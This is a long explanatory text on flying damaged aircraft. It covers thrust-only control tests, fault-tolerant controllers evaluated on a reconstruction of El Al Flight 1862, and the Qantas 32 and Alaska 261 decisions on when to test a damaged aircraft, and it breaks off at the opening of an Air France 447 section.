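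The engineers first tried the idea on an F-15 fighter. Pilots learned to land the simulated F-15 by hand after a few crashes, but the real aircraft was much harder to control, partly because adding thrust first made the nose drop. The team spent two years on flights and corrections to make the simulator match the aircraft. Kolano reported for FlightGlobal that the F-15 landed safely with the automatic system in April 1993, although the programme had judged a safe landing by hand unlikely. *Flight testing a propulsion-controlled aircraft emergency flight control system on an F-15* reports that the system also recovered the aircraft from a severe upset with its control surfaces locked.

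An MD-11 followed on 29 August 1995, making what NASA says were the first two landings by any transport aircraft controlled by engine power alone. The pilot used the ordinary autopilot knobs. Warwick explains that the vertical-speed knob changed the thrust of both wing engines together, and the heading knob changed the difference between them. Burcham, Burken and colleagues (1997) report in *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* that the programme needed only new software, and that over 25 hours of testing included a hands-off landing guided by the airport's radio beams.

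With practice, pilots working the throttles by hand could usually hold a flight path to within 2 or 3 degrees. A normal approach slopes down at only 3 degrees, so an error of that size can almost double the rate of descent or nearly stop it. In smooth air, the automatic system kept the MD-11 within half a degree. According to Aviation Today, NASA found that a new pilot could make a successful approach on the first attempt.

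The comparison of landings is less clear. Only one of four manual approaches in the MD-11 looked survivable, but another was going well at 500 feet when the pilot broke it off because a different test required a normal landing. The automatic landings were also easier than a real emergency would be. The aircraft was undamaged and landed with its flaps extended, at 175 to 180 knots the first two times. A real loss of hydraulics would leave an MD-11's flaps stuck. NASA did turn off all three hydraulic systems, but only at altitude. The tests are strong evidence that a computer can damp the phugoid, but weaker evidence that it could have landed United 232.

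### Why airlines did not adopt it

In 2004, no aircraft had the thrust-control system. Bill Burcham, who helped develop it, told Aviation Today that it arrived too late, because the MD-11 did not fly with it until six years after the Sioux City crash. By then the Federal Aviation Administration had required another remedy on the DC-10, a valve that closes when the third hydraulic system starts losing fluid. With the valve, pilots could still use the inner ailerons and move the horizontal tail slowly after damage like United 232's. The NTSB had also recommended backup power for the controls of new wide-body aircraft, and officials of the US pilots' union thought the board would have recommended thrust control if it had known about it.

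The full system needs digital flight and engine computers, which older aircraft lack. Burcham, Kaneshige and colleagues (1999) therefore tested simpler versions in simulators. In these, the existing automatic throttle controlled the thrust and the pilot steered by moving the throttles apart. Some of these versions worked well.

Supporters said the software would cost little, and one union official put it at less than the price of a full tank of fuel for the aircraft. But someone would also have had to pay for certification, and airlines would have had to equip whole fleets against a failure that almost none of their aircraft would ever have. After the Baghdad attack, a statement quoted in Defense Daily's *System enables safe landings with total failure of normal flight controls* urged the government to develop, certify and fund the system for airliners.

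### The less famous cases

United 232 and the Baghdad landing are well known because they went better than anyone could have expected. Judging the method by them alone is an example of *selection bias*, which arises when the cases people hear about differ systematically from the rest. Burcham and colleagues collected accidents and incidents in which crews used thrust or could have done. In these eight, crews relied on it at least partly to control pitch:

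| Year | Aircraft | Controls left besides thrust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | B-52 bomber, Ohio | Tail trim, spoilers, airbrakes | Aircraft destroyed, all eight crew survived |
| 1975 | C-5A transport, Saigon | Control surfaces on the wings | Crashed short of the runway, 138 died |
| 1977 | L-1011, Delta 1080 | Most controls, with one side of the tail jammed | Landed safely |
| 1981 | B-52 bomber, Georgia | Similar to the 1974 case | Hard landing, no injuries |
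| 1985 | Boeing 747, Japan Airlines 123 | Electric flaps | Crashed, 520 died |
| 1989 | DC-10, United 232 | None | Crashed on the runway, 111 or 112 died |
| 1991 | A-10 attack aircraft, Iraq | Normal roll controls | Landed safely |
| 2003 | Airbus A300, Baghdad | None | Landed, no injuries |

Four of the eight crews landed without injuries, but three of those four had other controls besides engine thrust. Of the three airliners that lost all their hydraulics, only the A300 landed without deaths.

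Lowering the landing gear steadied the Baghdad A300 but made two other aircraft harder to control. The crew of the C-5A, which was evacuating orphans from Vietnam, had practised with thrust for half an hour and rehearsed a landing at 10,000 feet. When they lowered the gear at 5,000 feet on the approach, it set off a phugoid, and the aircraft hit the ground a mile and a half short of the runway. The crew of the 1974 B-52 had also rehearsed successfully, but lost 8,000 feet when the gear came down. Both aircraft handled differently with the gear down than they had in rehearsal. Burcham and colleagues advise lowering the gear several thousand feet up, then spending 15 to 30 minutes learning how the aircraft responds with it down. Pilots call such a test a controllability check, and the crews of Qantas Flight 32 and Alaska Airlines Flight 261 also had to decide whether to make one.

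The list is incomplete. Flight control failures accounted for 18 percent of the more than 10,000 aircraft lost in Southeast Asia in the 1970s, and the figures do not show how many of those pilots tried to fly with thrust. The choice of accidents can also exaggerate the case for automation. The 1,098 deaths that its supporters cited in 2004 include some from accidents in which thrust might have helped but the crew did not use it.

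The United and DHL crews were still right to try flying on thrust alone, even with a small chance of success, because their normal controls were useless and they lost nothing by switching. The true success rate matters much more to a crew whose normal controls still partly work, because they have something to lose by improvising. A single recovery is weak evidence of that rate, even for the pilot who made it. Eight years after Sioux City, the United check captain who had worked the throttles there tried to land a 747 simulator the same way. He lined up well but could not damp the phugoid, and he was still 600 feet above the runway when he reached its start.

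## El Al Flight 1862 and the controllers tested on its reconstruction

Unlike the crews of United 232 and the Baghdad A300, who soon realised that their controls had stopped working, the crew of El Al Flight 1862 could still steer with some of theirs but didn't know what had happened to their aircraft. Their Boeing 747 freighter took off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport for Tel Aviv on 4 October 1992. Wanhill and Oldersma, in *Fatigue and Fracture in an Aircraft Engine Pylon*, report that about seven minutes later the inner engine on the right wing broke away and knocked off the outer one. The crew reported a fire and a loss of thrust on that side, and turned back. They overshot their first approach, lost control while lining up for the second, and crashed into an apartment building in the Bijlmermeer suburb, killing many people.

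The engines tore open the front edge of the right wing as they broke away and disabled two hydraulic systems. The aircraft lost the outer flaps, the right outer aileron, two of its four elevator sections and about half of its spoilers, the panels on top of the wing that help to roll the aircraft. The crew knew only that two engines were giving no thrust. So, according to Maciejowski and Jones in *MPC Fault-Tolerant Flight Control Case Study*, they thought the engines were probably on fire and hurried to land, and they didn't consider that the wing might now fly differently.

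### Why slowing down was dangerous

*Intelligent Flight Control Systems Evaluation for Loss-of-Control Recovery and Prevention* (2017), a paper from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and its partners, reports that flight recorder data show the crew had almost no control left at about 260 knots. They needed full rudder pedal, 60 to 70 percent of the control wheel's travel and high thrust from the two left engines. But a 747 normally lands at a much lower speed. In later simulator tests with milder failures, pilots flew the approach at about 170 knots.

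The force on a control surface is proportional to the square of the airspeed, so slowing from 260 to 220 knots reduces it by 28 percent. The left engines' thrust, which swings the nose to the right, does not fall in the same proportion. The wing must also meet the air at a steeper angle to carry the same weight at the lower speed. Its lift coefficient, which is the lift per square metre of wing divided by the dynamic pressure of the air, must be about 40 percent higher at 220 knots than at 260.

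At high angles of attack, the air separated from the damaged part of the right wing, which lost lift and dropped. NLR estimates that the damage added about 10 percent to the aircraft's drag at low angles of attack and 20 to 30 percent at high ones. An aircraft with that much drag sinks, and a pilot's natural response is to add power. But all the power was on the left, so adding it turned the aircraft further to the right. Banking made the problem worse because a 25-degree bank requires 10 percent more lift. Pilots slow down, raise the nose and add power on every approach, and on this aircraft each of those actions reduced the control the crew had left.

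The flight envelope had shrunk, and no instrument showed its new limits. Those limits depended on more than speed, and slowing down could even help if the aircraft was descending and needed little thrust. According to NLR's reconstruction, the crew could have flown an approach at 200 to 210 knots if they had first dumped enough fuel to reduce the weight from about 700,000 to 578,000 pounds. An aircraft that much lighter can fly 9 percent slower at the same angle of attack. But a crew who believe they are on fire have a strong reason not to spend time dumping fuel.

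Investigators disagreed about whether anyone could have saved the flight. The Netherlands Aviation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report 92-11* called a safe landing "highly improbable, if not virtually impossible", in a passage quoted by the Aviation Safety Network. In 1997, researchers at Delft University of Technology and NLR concluded that the aircraft was recoverable with unconventional flying. The Board had not known the full extent of the wing damage. The Delft result, however, depends on the aircraft being lighter and landing very fast. A 747 that lost one engine over Anchorage in 1993 gives the Delft conclusion some support. Its pilot managed to land even though he also needed up to full rudder and a large control wheel deflection, but he still had three engines.

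### Rebuilding the flight as a test

The recorder tape had broken in four places and held only one reading per second. The Delft researchers filled the gaps by interpolation and engineering judgement, then fed the pilots' recorded control movements into a computer model of the 747. A simple feedback controller corrected the simulated aircraft wherever it deviated from the recorded one. The size of these corrections measured the model's error, so the researchers adjusted the damaged wing's lift and drag to make them as small as possible. They had first checked the method on the departure, before the engines came off.

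*A Benchmark for Fault Tolerant Flight Control Evaluation* (Smaili, Breeman and colleagues, 2013) describes how 13 organisations in GARTEUR, a European research group, turned this model into a benchmark called RECOVER from 2004 to 2008. The benchmark's six failure cases include runaways, in which a control surface moves to an extreme position without any command.

| Failure | What the controller can still use | Severity |
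|---|---|---|
| Stuck elevator | Movable tailplane, ailerons, unequal thrust | Major |
| Stuck aileron | Other ailerons, spoilers | Major |
| Tailplane runaway | Elevators, ailerons, flaps, unequal thrust | Critical |
| Rudder runaway | Other surfaces, unequal thrust | Critical |
| Loss of the tail fin | Other surfaces, unequal thrust | Catastrophic |
| El Al damage | Remaining surfaces, engines and sensors | Catastrophic |

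Each test starts in normal flight. After the failure, the controller must steady the aircraft, turn it, and follow the radio beams that mark the runway's centreline and the descent path. Just before the runway, a simulated gust shifts the aircraft sideways. In the two catastrophic cases, the criteria put more weight on the aircraft's final state than on how closely it followed the planned path. The benchmark leaves out the landing because nobody had a realistic model of how the damaged aircraft would behave close to the ground.

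The group's members developed eight fault-tolerant controllers, and pilots tried five of them in SIMONA, a moving-base flight simulator at Delft. Six airline pilots took part, and five of them, all qualified on the 747, rated one of the new controllers against the ordinary controls on the Cooper-Harper scale. They flew each configuration once. In one task, they had to bank to 20 degrees and hold the angle within 1 degree for the best performance, or within 2 degrees for adequate performance.

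| Condition | Ordinary controls | Fault-tolerant controller |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | Mostly 1–3 | Mostly 1–3 |
| El Al damage | 4–6 | About 1–3 |
| Rudder runaway | Mostly 4–6, falling to 7–9 in turning tasks | About 4–6 |

The figure of 4 to 6 for the El Al damage applies only above the minimum control speed. A prepared pilot could fly the damaged aircraft with ordinary controls as long as it stayed above that speed.

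### A controller that identifies the damage

The controller in that table used *adaptive nonlinear dynamic inversion*. NASA's F-15 controller also used dynamic inversion, but with a fixed model and neural networks to correct it. The Delft team updated the model itself.

Lombaerts, Smaili and colleagues, in *Piloted Simulator Evaluation Results of New Fault-Tolerant Flight Control Algorithm*, describe the update as two steps. A filter first combines the air, inertial, magnetic and satellite measurements to estimate the aircraft's motion, the wind and any constant sensor errors. A running least-squares calculation then estimates how strongly each motion and each control surface turns the aircraft. Splitting the problem this way confines the difficult nonlinear part to the first step. The controller then calculates

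u = b⁻¹(x) · (ν − a(x))

where x is the aircraft's state, ν is the acceleration the pilot's command calls for, a(x) is the acceleration the aircraft would have with its surfaces centred, b(x) is the acceleration that each unit of surface movement adds, and u is the surface movement.

Suppose the damage accelerates the aircraft's roll to the right by 4 degrees per second per second, and each degree of aileron counters 0.25 degrees per second per second of that. To keep the wings level, ν must be 0. With a model of the healthy aircraft, a = 0, so the controller commands no aileron and feedback has to make the whole correction. With the updated model, it commands 16 degrees. The ailerons can move about 20 degrees, so they can hold the wings level while the pilot's wheel stays centred.

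If the aircraft then slows from 260 to 220 knots while the roll to the right stays the same, each degree of aileron is worth only 0.18, and countering the roll would take 22 degrees, which is more than the ailerons can reach. The pilot feels no warning because the controller has been making the correction for him. With ordinary controls, he would have had to hold the wheel further and further over as the aircraft slowed.

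Something similar happened in the simulator to a pilot using the new controller. He let the speed fall to a little over 100 metres per second (about 200 knots), and the aircraft began to roll right almost uncontrollably. Opening the throttles made the roll worse. He eventually steadied the aircraft, but by then it was too low and slow to line up with the runway. The controller's successful compensation had hidden the problem, as it had with the X-15's adaptive controller. NLR calls the loss of handling "clifflike" and recommends that any such controller also show the pilot the limits of the flight envelope.

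Maciejowski and Jones foresaw that perfect compensation might hide a fault from the pilot, and suggested a display that shows when the controller is using its actuators in an unusual way, and by how much. In the example, a gauge showing 16 of 20 degrees would have given some warning. The SIMONA cockpit did show the surface positions, so such a display may need to show the remaining margin or the minimum speed directly.

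The ratings for the rudder runaway improved less, even though pilots no longer had to hold any correction. The controller stopped unwanted rotation but did not undo the angle the aircraft had already reached or use unequal thrust. The aircraft therefore flew steadily but tilted or slightly sideways, which the pilots found disturbing. Some also kept pressing the rudder pedals, although the researchers had told them the rudder had failed.

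### A controller that does not look for the damage

The crew did not know the full extent of the damage, and Alwi, Edwards and colleagues (2010) started from that fact in *Evaluation of a Sliding Mode Fault Tolerant Controller for the EL-AL Incident*. They built their controller from a model of the undamaged aircraft and gave it no fault detection, so it is largely passive, though one of its gains adapts.

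*Sliding-mode control* compares the aircraft with a reference model, as NASA's controllers did. The difference between the two states is e, and the controller combines its components into a shorter list of numbers, σ = S·e. The designers choose S so that whenever σ is zero, the remaining errors die away at a known rate. The controller therefore concentrates on pushing σ to zero. Besides an ordinary feedback term, it applies

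νₙ = −(ρ + η) · σ / (‖σ‖ + δ)

where η and δ are constants and ‖σ‖ is the size of σ. Without δ, the push would have the same strength however small σ was, and the surfaces would chatter back and forth across zero. The small δ smooths it. The gain ρ grows while ‖σ‖ is above a threshold and slowly falls afterwards, up to a fixed limit.

*Control allocation* then divides the desired rotation among the actuators in fixed proportions, according to how strongly each one normally acts. Suppose two equal surfaces share a task and one fails. The controller still sends half the command to the failed surface, so the aircraft gets half the response. As the error grows, the controller increases its command, and the working surface moves further until the response is right. The controller can therefore correct the error without identifying which surface failed, provided that the working one has enough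 travel left.

The paper gives a stability test that combines the worst effect of failed actuators with a bound on how much the damage changes the aircraft's dynamics. The result must be below 1, and it was 0.13 for pitch and speed and 0.89 for roll and yaw, where the El Al damage was worst. The proof does not include the control surfaces' limits or the steady push from the damaged wing. The bound came from the El Al scenario, so the designers used knowledge of the damage to check the controller, though not to build it.

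Three pilots flew with the controller, setting heading, height and speed on the autopilot panel. Alwi and colleagues deliberately tested it outside its design conditions, with the aircraft 54 tonnes heavier and 80 knots faster than the controller was designed for. In the published run, the damaged aircraft could barely climb, but it followed the descent path to within half a degree until the simulation stopped at 50 feet. When a pilot used the ordinary controls instead, he or she lost control at about 220 knots, and the aircraft rolled almost 80 degrees to the right and crashed, much as the real one had.

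The two runs do not show that the new controller could have kept the aircraft under control at 220 knots, because it slowed only to about 233. It also never commanded more than 15 degrees of bank. Alwi and colleagues justify that limit by normal airline practice, but it also kept the aircraft inside its damaged flight envelope, which another analysis put at under 20 degrees of bank. The new controller also had better hardware than a real 747, where mechanical links keep the outer ailerons still until the flaps extend past 5 degrees. The benchmark gives new controllers a fly-by-wire version in which every surface moves separately, so the left outer aileron became available again. Some of the improvement may come from that change rather than the sliding-mode method.

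### A controller that needs a diagnosis

Maciejowski and Jones used *model predictive control*, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead. Ten times a second, their controller predicts the aircraft's motion over the next 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds, and compares it with how a healthy 747 would respond to the same pilot commands. In simplified form, it chooses the surface movements and thrust that

minimise Σ ‖x(i) − x_ref(i)‖², for i = 1 to 12

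subject to the limits on how far and how fast each actuator can move. Here x(i) is the predicted state and x_ref(i) is the healthy aircraft's. The controller carries out the first step of the plan, measures the result and plans again.

This scheme easily represents a jammed surface by setting its upper and lower limits to the same number, and a damaged wing by changing the model. Of the three designs, only this one includes the actuators' limits in its calculation. This was necessary because one engine and one rudder reached their limits. In simulation, the controller flew turns like those the crew had needed and descended to ground level without entering the condition in which the real aircraft was lost.

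But the test assumed that a diagnosis system, which did not exist, would give the controller a correct description of the damage. A second predictive controller took the place of the pilot. The controller also needed considerable tuning for this one scenario. Maciejowski and Jones claim only to have shown that the approach is plausible. They don't know how a controller should recognise that its original goals are out of reach, or what it should aim for instead.

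They also argue that the crew stayed in the air for almost 15 minutes after the failure, which would leave plenty of time to diagnose it. But 15 minutes seems to be the length of the whole flight. In the recorder data in NLR's paper, the engine separation occurs at 378 seconds and the record ends at 874, so a diagnosis system would have had about eight minutes.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

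Together, the tests are good evidence that software can make this damaged aircraft much easier to fly. Three quite different methods achieved this, using information about the damage that ranged from none to a complete description. There is much weaker evidence that one of them would have saved Flight 1862.

The designers had access to the benchmark, so they could adjust their controllers to its aircraft and damage. Different wing damage might have needed different settings. A fairer trial would keep some failures secret until the designs were final.

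Another limitation is that the researchers fitted the model to a few minutes of flight, most of it at around 260 knots, so it extrapolates at lower weights and speeds. NLR writes that piloted tests in SIMONA confirmed the prediction of a controllable approach at 200 to 210 knots, but SIMONA was running the same model, so the tests show only that a pilot can fly the model. Lombaerts and colleagues had valid damage data only with the landing gear up and the flaps almost fully retracted. Lowering the gear can change how a damaged aircraft handles, as the C-5A and B-52 crews discovered.

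The pilots also knew which failure was coming and when. The researchers did this to compare handling fairly, because a pilot surprised under the ordinary controls would have made the new controller look better. But it also meant the pilots didn't have to work out what had happened, which the real crew never managed to do.

NLR wrote in its summary that pilots "experienced no difficulties in conducting a safe approach and landing", but the rated runs ended at 500 feet, and one pilot could not line up with the runway. The workload averages for part of the approach exclude one of the five runs that combined the El Al damage with the new controller, because the aircraft had left its flight envelope. Since so few pilots flew each case, and each flew it only once, the excluded run matters more than a small difference in the ratings.

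### RECONFIGURE

A later European project, RECONFIGURE (2013 to 2016), dealt with less dramatic failures. Airliners' computers already respond to certain faults of this kind by switching to simpler control laws, which are more robust but give the pilot less help and protection. The project aimed to keep the normal functions working for longer and so delay or avoid that switch, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service.

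Airbus supplied a detailed aircraft model made of 38 smaller models and checked against wind-tunnel data and some flight data. Its partners received most of the model as a black box that they could run but not inspect. The test cases included ice on the wings, control surfaces that had failed completely, and wrong or missing measurements of airspeed and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. An airliner usually has three sensors for each of these measurements and can reject one that differs from the other two. In some of the project's tests, two or all three were wrong in the same way, so a majority vote could select the wrong value.

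The RECONFIGURE project added the requirements that a manufacturer would impose. Designers of the sensor monitors had to meet limits on false alarms, missed faults and the error in the value passed to the controller. The project also examined computing load and ease of certification. The Delft controller had needed much more computing than the ordinary controls, taking 2.6 milliseconds per step against their 0.02. NLR judged that the benchmark's controllers probably still needed too much computing power for the aircraft computers of the time.

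Engineers then tested the best designs in Airbus's flight simulator, using situations based on real flights, some with recorded winds. These tests brought the designs to level 4 on a nine-level scale of technological maturity. They still needed tests on rigs with real actuators and then in flight. For failed control surfaces, the project assumed, as Maciejowski and Jones had, that something else had already detected the fault correctly.

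## Qantas Flight 32 and Alaska Airlines Flight 261: when to test a damaged aircraft

A crew can test what a damaged aircraft can still do, but the test can make the damage worse. On Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, an engine burst and damaged many systems of an Airbus A380. The crew tested the aircraft's handling before and during the approach, and landed without injuries. On Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000, the crew tried repeatedly to free a jammed stabiliser, the movable tailplane that balances an aircraft in pitch. One attempt sent the aircraft into a dive. The crew recovered, but about ten minutes later they lost control again, and all 88 people aboard died.

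### Fifty minutes of warnings

Qantas Flight 32, an A380, left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010 with 469 people aboard. Four minutes later, at about 7,000 feet, a turbine disc in the inner left engine burst. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), describes how fragments tore through the wing and belly, damaged about 650 wires and started a fuel leak. The aircraft lost one of its two hydraulic systems, the use of the slats on the front of its wings, some of its roll control, much of its braking and the ability to dump fuel.

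The A380's monitoring system, ECAM, displays a procedure for each fault it detects, with the most urgent first. It now had dozens of messages. The crew considered returning at once, climbing or holding. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they circled at 7,400 feet near the airport and kept reviewing that choice as they worked.

The first round of procedures took about 50 minutes. Early on, the pilots doubted the warnings because some concerned the hydraulic system powered by the right-hand engines, and the debris had hit the left side. They checked the engine and hydraulic displays, decided that ECAM was probably working, and continued with its procedures. Airbus later confirmed that every message matched a real condition. The crew also used their own judgement. They stopped moving fuel between tanks because they did not know whether the fuel system was intact, and the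 second officer walked into the cabin to look at the leak.

The crew then calculated whether they could stop on the 4,000-metre runway. They entered nine failed systems and the maximum permitted landing weight, and the program found no solution. When they entered the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, it predicted a stop with 100 metres to spare. The heavier aircraft seemed to need less runway because the program added a safety margin for each failure at weights up to the landing limit, but only one margin in total above it. Airbus later calculated that with full braking the aircraft would have had 1,700 metres left. It stopped about 150 metres from the end, mainly because the crew did not use full braking throughout. The ATSB warned that such an overcautious result could lead another crew to delay a landing or divert when they should not.

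### The controllability check

In a *controllability check*, pilots fly a damaged aircraft by hand, at a safe height, in the configuration and at the speeds they will need for landing. The Qantas captain made his first check before leaving the holding pattern. He disconnected the autopilot, tested the handling and then reconnected the autopilot. The crew could not see the control surfaces from the cockpit, so they watched a display that showed how far each one moved.

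The crew then asked for a long approach, configured the aircraft for landing in stages, and checked the handling again after each change. Air traffic control brought them down gradually to 4,000 feet and lined them up 20 nautical miles from the runway. The landing gear was down nine minutes before touchdown, so the crew tested the full landing configuration on the approach rather than in the holding pattern.

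The crew still met surprises after these checks. The autopilot disconnected twice during the approach, and the captain flew the last 800 feet by hand. Two low-energy warnings sounded, and he added thrust each time. A stall warning followed three feet above the runway. All three warnings were genuine, although Airbus found that the aircraft had kept its safety margins.

The damaged A380 would probably have landed safely without the crew's checks, since in Airbus's simulator it remained easy to control even with large differences in fuel between the wings. But the crew could not have known that, and the checks had little downside beyond taking some time while the plane leaked fuel.

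### Trying to free a jammed stabiliser

The stabiliser of Alaska 261's MD-83 pivoted near its rear edge, and a long screw turning in a nut moved its front edge up and down. A primary electric motor or a weaker alternate could turn the screw. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the airline had not greased the screw enough, and about 90 percent of the thickness of the nut's threads had worn away. The rest sheared off during the flight on 31 January 2000. As the aircraft climbed through 23,400 feet after leaving Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, the screw jammed in the nut.

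The pilots then had to pull on their control columns to hold the nose up. The NTSB estimated the combined force from both columns:

| Stage of the flight | Pull needed |
|---|---|
| Climbing by hand after the jam | Up to 50 pounds |
| Level at 280 knots, for 24 minutes | About 30 pounds |
| Level at 301 knots, for 82 minutes | About 10 pounds |
| Recovering from the first dive | 130 to 140 pounds |
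| Level again, about two minutes later | About 120 pounds |

Flying faster and burning fuel made the aircraft easier to hold, but the stabiliser was still jammed. The crew later reconnected the autopilot, against their checklist, and it hid the remaining imbalance by moving the elevators for them.

They had also tried to move the stabiliser with every switch available. Each time they ran the primary motor, an electrical meter jumped to its maximum, a sign that the motor was pushing but the screw was not turning. The NTSB thought they should have concluded from this that the jam was too strong for the motor. If so, running the motor again could add force to the screw while giving them very little new information.

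The crew reported the problem to the airline's dispatchers and mechanics. Shortly after 16:08, a mechanic in Los Angeles asked whether they had tried both sets of trim switches, and the captain said they had tried everything. The mechanic then asked about the meter. Less than half a minute later, the captain apparently ran the primary motor once more, and the jam broke. The air pulled the screw up through the stripped nut, and within four seconds the stabiliser had moved beyond its normal limit. The aircraft dived from 31,050 feet to about 24,000 feet in 80 seconds before the pilots regained control.

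The first officer said, "Whatever we did is no good, don't do that again." Only a stop at the bottom of the screw now held the stabiliser. The stop pulled on a tube inside the screw, and neither the pilots nor the mechanics could have known that the tube was cracking from fatigue.

### The flap test and the final dive

The captain told air traffic control that he wanted to descend, change the aircraft's configuration over the bay and make sure he could control it. At about 18,000 feet, the crew extended the slats and then the flaps, and he found the aircraft "pretty stable". He noted that they still had to slow from 250 knots to 180. Nine seconds later, for reasons the NTSB could not determine, he had the flaps and slats retracted, and the aircraft sped up.

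The captain then suggested lowering the nose to take the load off the tail, apparently to try the trim again. The first officer replied that if the aircraft was controllable, they should just try to land it, and the captain agreed. Seconds later they felt a series of thumps as the tube broke. The stabiliser came to rest against brackets at the top of the fin that were not designed to hold it. The captain called for the slats and flaps again, and as these moved, the brackets failed. The nose dropped at up to 25 degrees per second and the aircraft rolled onto its back. The pilots tried to regain control for another 80 seconds before it hit the Pacific.

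### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB called the crew's decision not to return to Puerto Vallarta "understandable". The crew had no checklist instruction to land as soon as possible, and the aircraft was 6,500 pounds too heavy for a normal landing. It could not dump fuel and would have taken about 45 minutes to burn off the excess. For most of the flight, the handling gave no sign that the damage would get worse.

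Later, the crew chose to divert to Los Angeles instead of continuing to San Francisco as planned. The NTSB judged this decision "prudent and appropriate" and found that the airline's dispatchers had apparently tried to talk the crew out of it. One dispatcher warned the captain that air traffic delays could hold the aircraft in Los Angeles for an hour or more.

The attempts to free the stabiliser went well beyond the checklist, and the last one broke the jam. But the investigators could not determine how much the attempts contributed to the crash. The threads had already failed, and nobody knows how long the jam would otherwise have held. The probable cause was the failure of the threads, which had worn because the airline greased them too little.

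The investigators criticised how the crew tested the flaps, not the decision to test them. The captain had not told the first officer what to expect or asked for a slower extension, and by retracting the flaps he gave up a stable configuration that would have helped them land. The tube broke 55 seconds after he ordered the retraction, too soon for a landing from 18,000 feet, so leaving the flaps out could have saved them only if it had also put less strain on the tube.

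Ten days after the crash, Boeing advised crews with a faulty stabiliser to complete the checklist, attempt nothing further and "consider" landing at the nearest suitable airport. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration, called for a firmer rule. If the aircraft is controllable, the crew should do only what the checklist says. Once they have found that neither trim motor works, they should not try to use either one, directly or through the autopilot, and should land. The rule does not cover cases like that of the DHL crew over Baghdad, who had to experiment with their throttles because they had no other controls.

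### What a test is worth

An invented example shows how to weigh a controllability check. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a damaged aircraft will be uncontrollable with its flaps and gear down. The crew will crash if they discover this just above the runway, but if they discover it at height, they can raise them again and land another way in 95 percent of cases. The check itself adds t to the probability of a crash.

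Without the test, the probability of a crash is 0.2. With it, the probability is

0.2 × 0.05 + t = 0.01 + t

so the test pays as long as t is below 0.19.

That limit is generous, but it assumes the test is realistic and the crew can use the result. If half of the problems don't appear at altitude, the limit falls to 0.095. The C-5A crew's rehearsal, for example, did not show them how the aircraft would handle with its gear down. If the crew have no other way to land, they gain almost nothing by finding out early, and the limit is close to zero.

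The same arithmetic is much less favourable to a repair attempt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that landing with a jammed stabiliser carries a 2 percent risk of a crash, and that one more try with the motor has a 10 percent chance of freeing it and removing that risk. On average, the try removes 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, of crash risk, so it is justified only if it adds less than that. After several failures the chance of success is lower still, and each attempt may strain the mechanism further.

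A controllability check also adds less risk than a repair attempt because the crew have to lower the flaps and gear anyway. Testing them early moves most of that risk to a height where the crew may recover. If the crew then leave the flaps and gear down, they take the risk only once. The Alaska crew retracted their flaps and slats and had to extend them again.

### Reversibility and height

A test is *reversible* if the crew can return the aircraft to its earlier condition afterwards. Pilots can normally retract flaps or run a trim motor backwards. But on Alaska 261, the jam was holding the stabiliser in place, and once the jam broke, the crew could not undo that with any switch. After the first dive, the captain said he had trimmed one way and the stabiliser had gone the other. A crew therefore have to judge whether they can reverse a control on the damaged aircraft, which is hard when they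 don't know what has broken.

The Qantas crew also chose a reversible option after landing. Fuel was leaking, and the outer left engine would not shut down. They let the passengers leave slowly by stairs on the right, while cabin crew stood ready at the other doors to release the escape slides. They could still order a full evacuation at any moment, but could not have reversed one. The ATSB cites a US study in which 8 percent of the people in emergency evacuations were injured.

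Height gives a crew time to recover if a test goes badly. In the terms of the Simplex designs described earlier, a test is safe if even its worst outcome leaves the aircraft inside its recoverable set. The Alaska crew lost about 7,000 feet in their first dive and survived because they started at 31,050 feet. By that measure, the Qantas crew had little height to spare at 7,400 feet, and even less when they tested the landing configuration on the approach. They reduced the risk by changing one thing at a time, so that a bad response was more likely to appear while it was still small. Height no longer helped the Alaska crew once the stabiliser had moved too far for any control input to overcome.

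### Dual control

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum formulated this problem mathematically and called it *dual control*. Every action both moves the system and produces a measurement the controller can learn from.

Suppose a controller does not know how strongly a control surface works. Its strength is b, and a command u produces the response

y = b·u + noise

If P is the variance of the controller's estimate of b before the command, and R is the variance of the noise, then the variance afterwards is

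P′ = 1 / (1/P + u²/R)

With P and R both equal to 1, a command of zero leaves the variance at 1, a command of 1 halves it, and a command of 3 cuts it to 0.1. Larger movements give the controller more information, but they also disturb the aircraft more.

Feldbaum's solution is to choose the command that minimises the total expected cost, now and later:

V(B) = min over u of [ cost of u now + expected V(B′) ]

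Here B is the controller's current set of probabilities about the system, B′ is the set it will have after seeing the response, and V is the lowest expected cost from then on. The second term accounts for the value of learning, since a controller that knows more can choose better commands later. The controller tends to give smaller commands when it is unsure of their effect, which is called *caution*, and larger or more varied commands when the information is worth the disturbance, which is called *probing*. Probing becomes less valuable near the end of a task because little time remains to use what it reveals, which is one reason to test an aircraft well before it reaches the runway.

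Engineers can rarely solve this equation exactly because B can take too many forms. They usually design an ordinary controller and add small test signals, like those that identified faults on the simulated Mars satellite.

In the simple example, the command reveals b without changing it, but on Alaska 261, running the motor changed the mechanism the crew were trying to understand. The equation can allow for that only if the designer's model includes the possibility that a command will break something. The pilots had trained for a jammed or runaway stabiliser, but not for a screw that had stripped its nut. The calculation cannot protect against harm that nobody has modelled, but a fixed limit on what the crew may try, such as the checklist rule the NTSB recommended, offers some protection.

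## Air France Flight 447: a sensor fault and a sudden handover

Unlike the Qantas and Alaska aircraft, the Airbus A330 that flew as Air France Flight 447 was undamaged, and its engines and controls worked until it hit the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. For about a minute, ice made some or all of its airspeed readings wrong. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot who took over raised the nose until the wings stalled, meaning they met the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed and reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

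### How ice disconnected the autopilot

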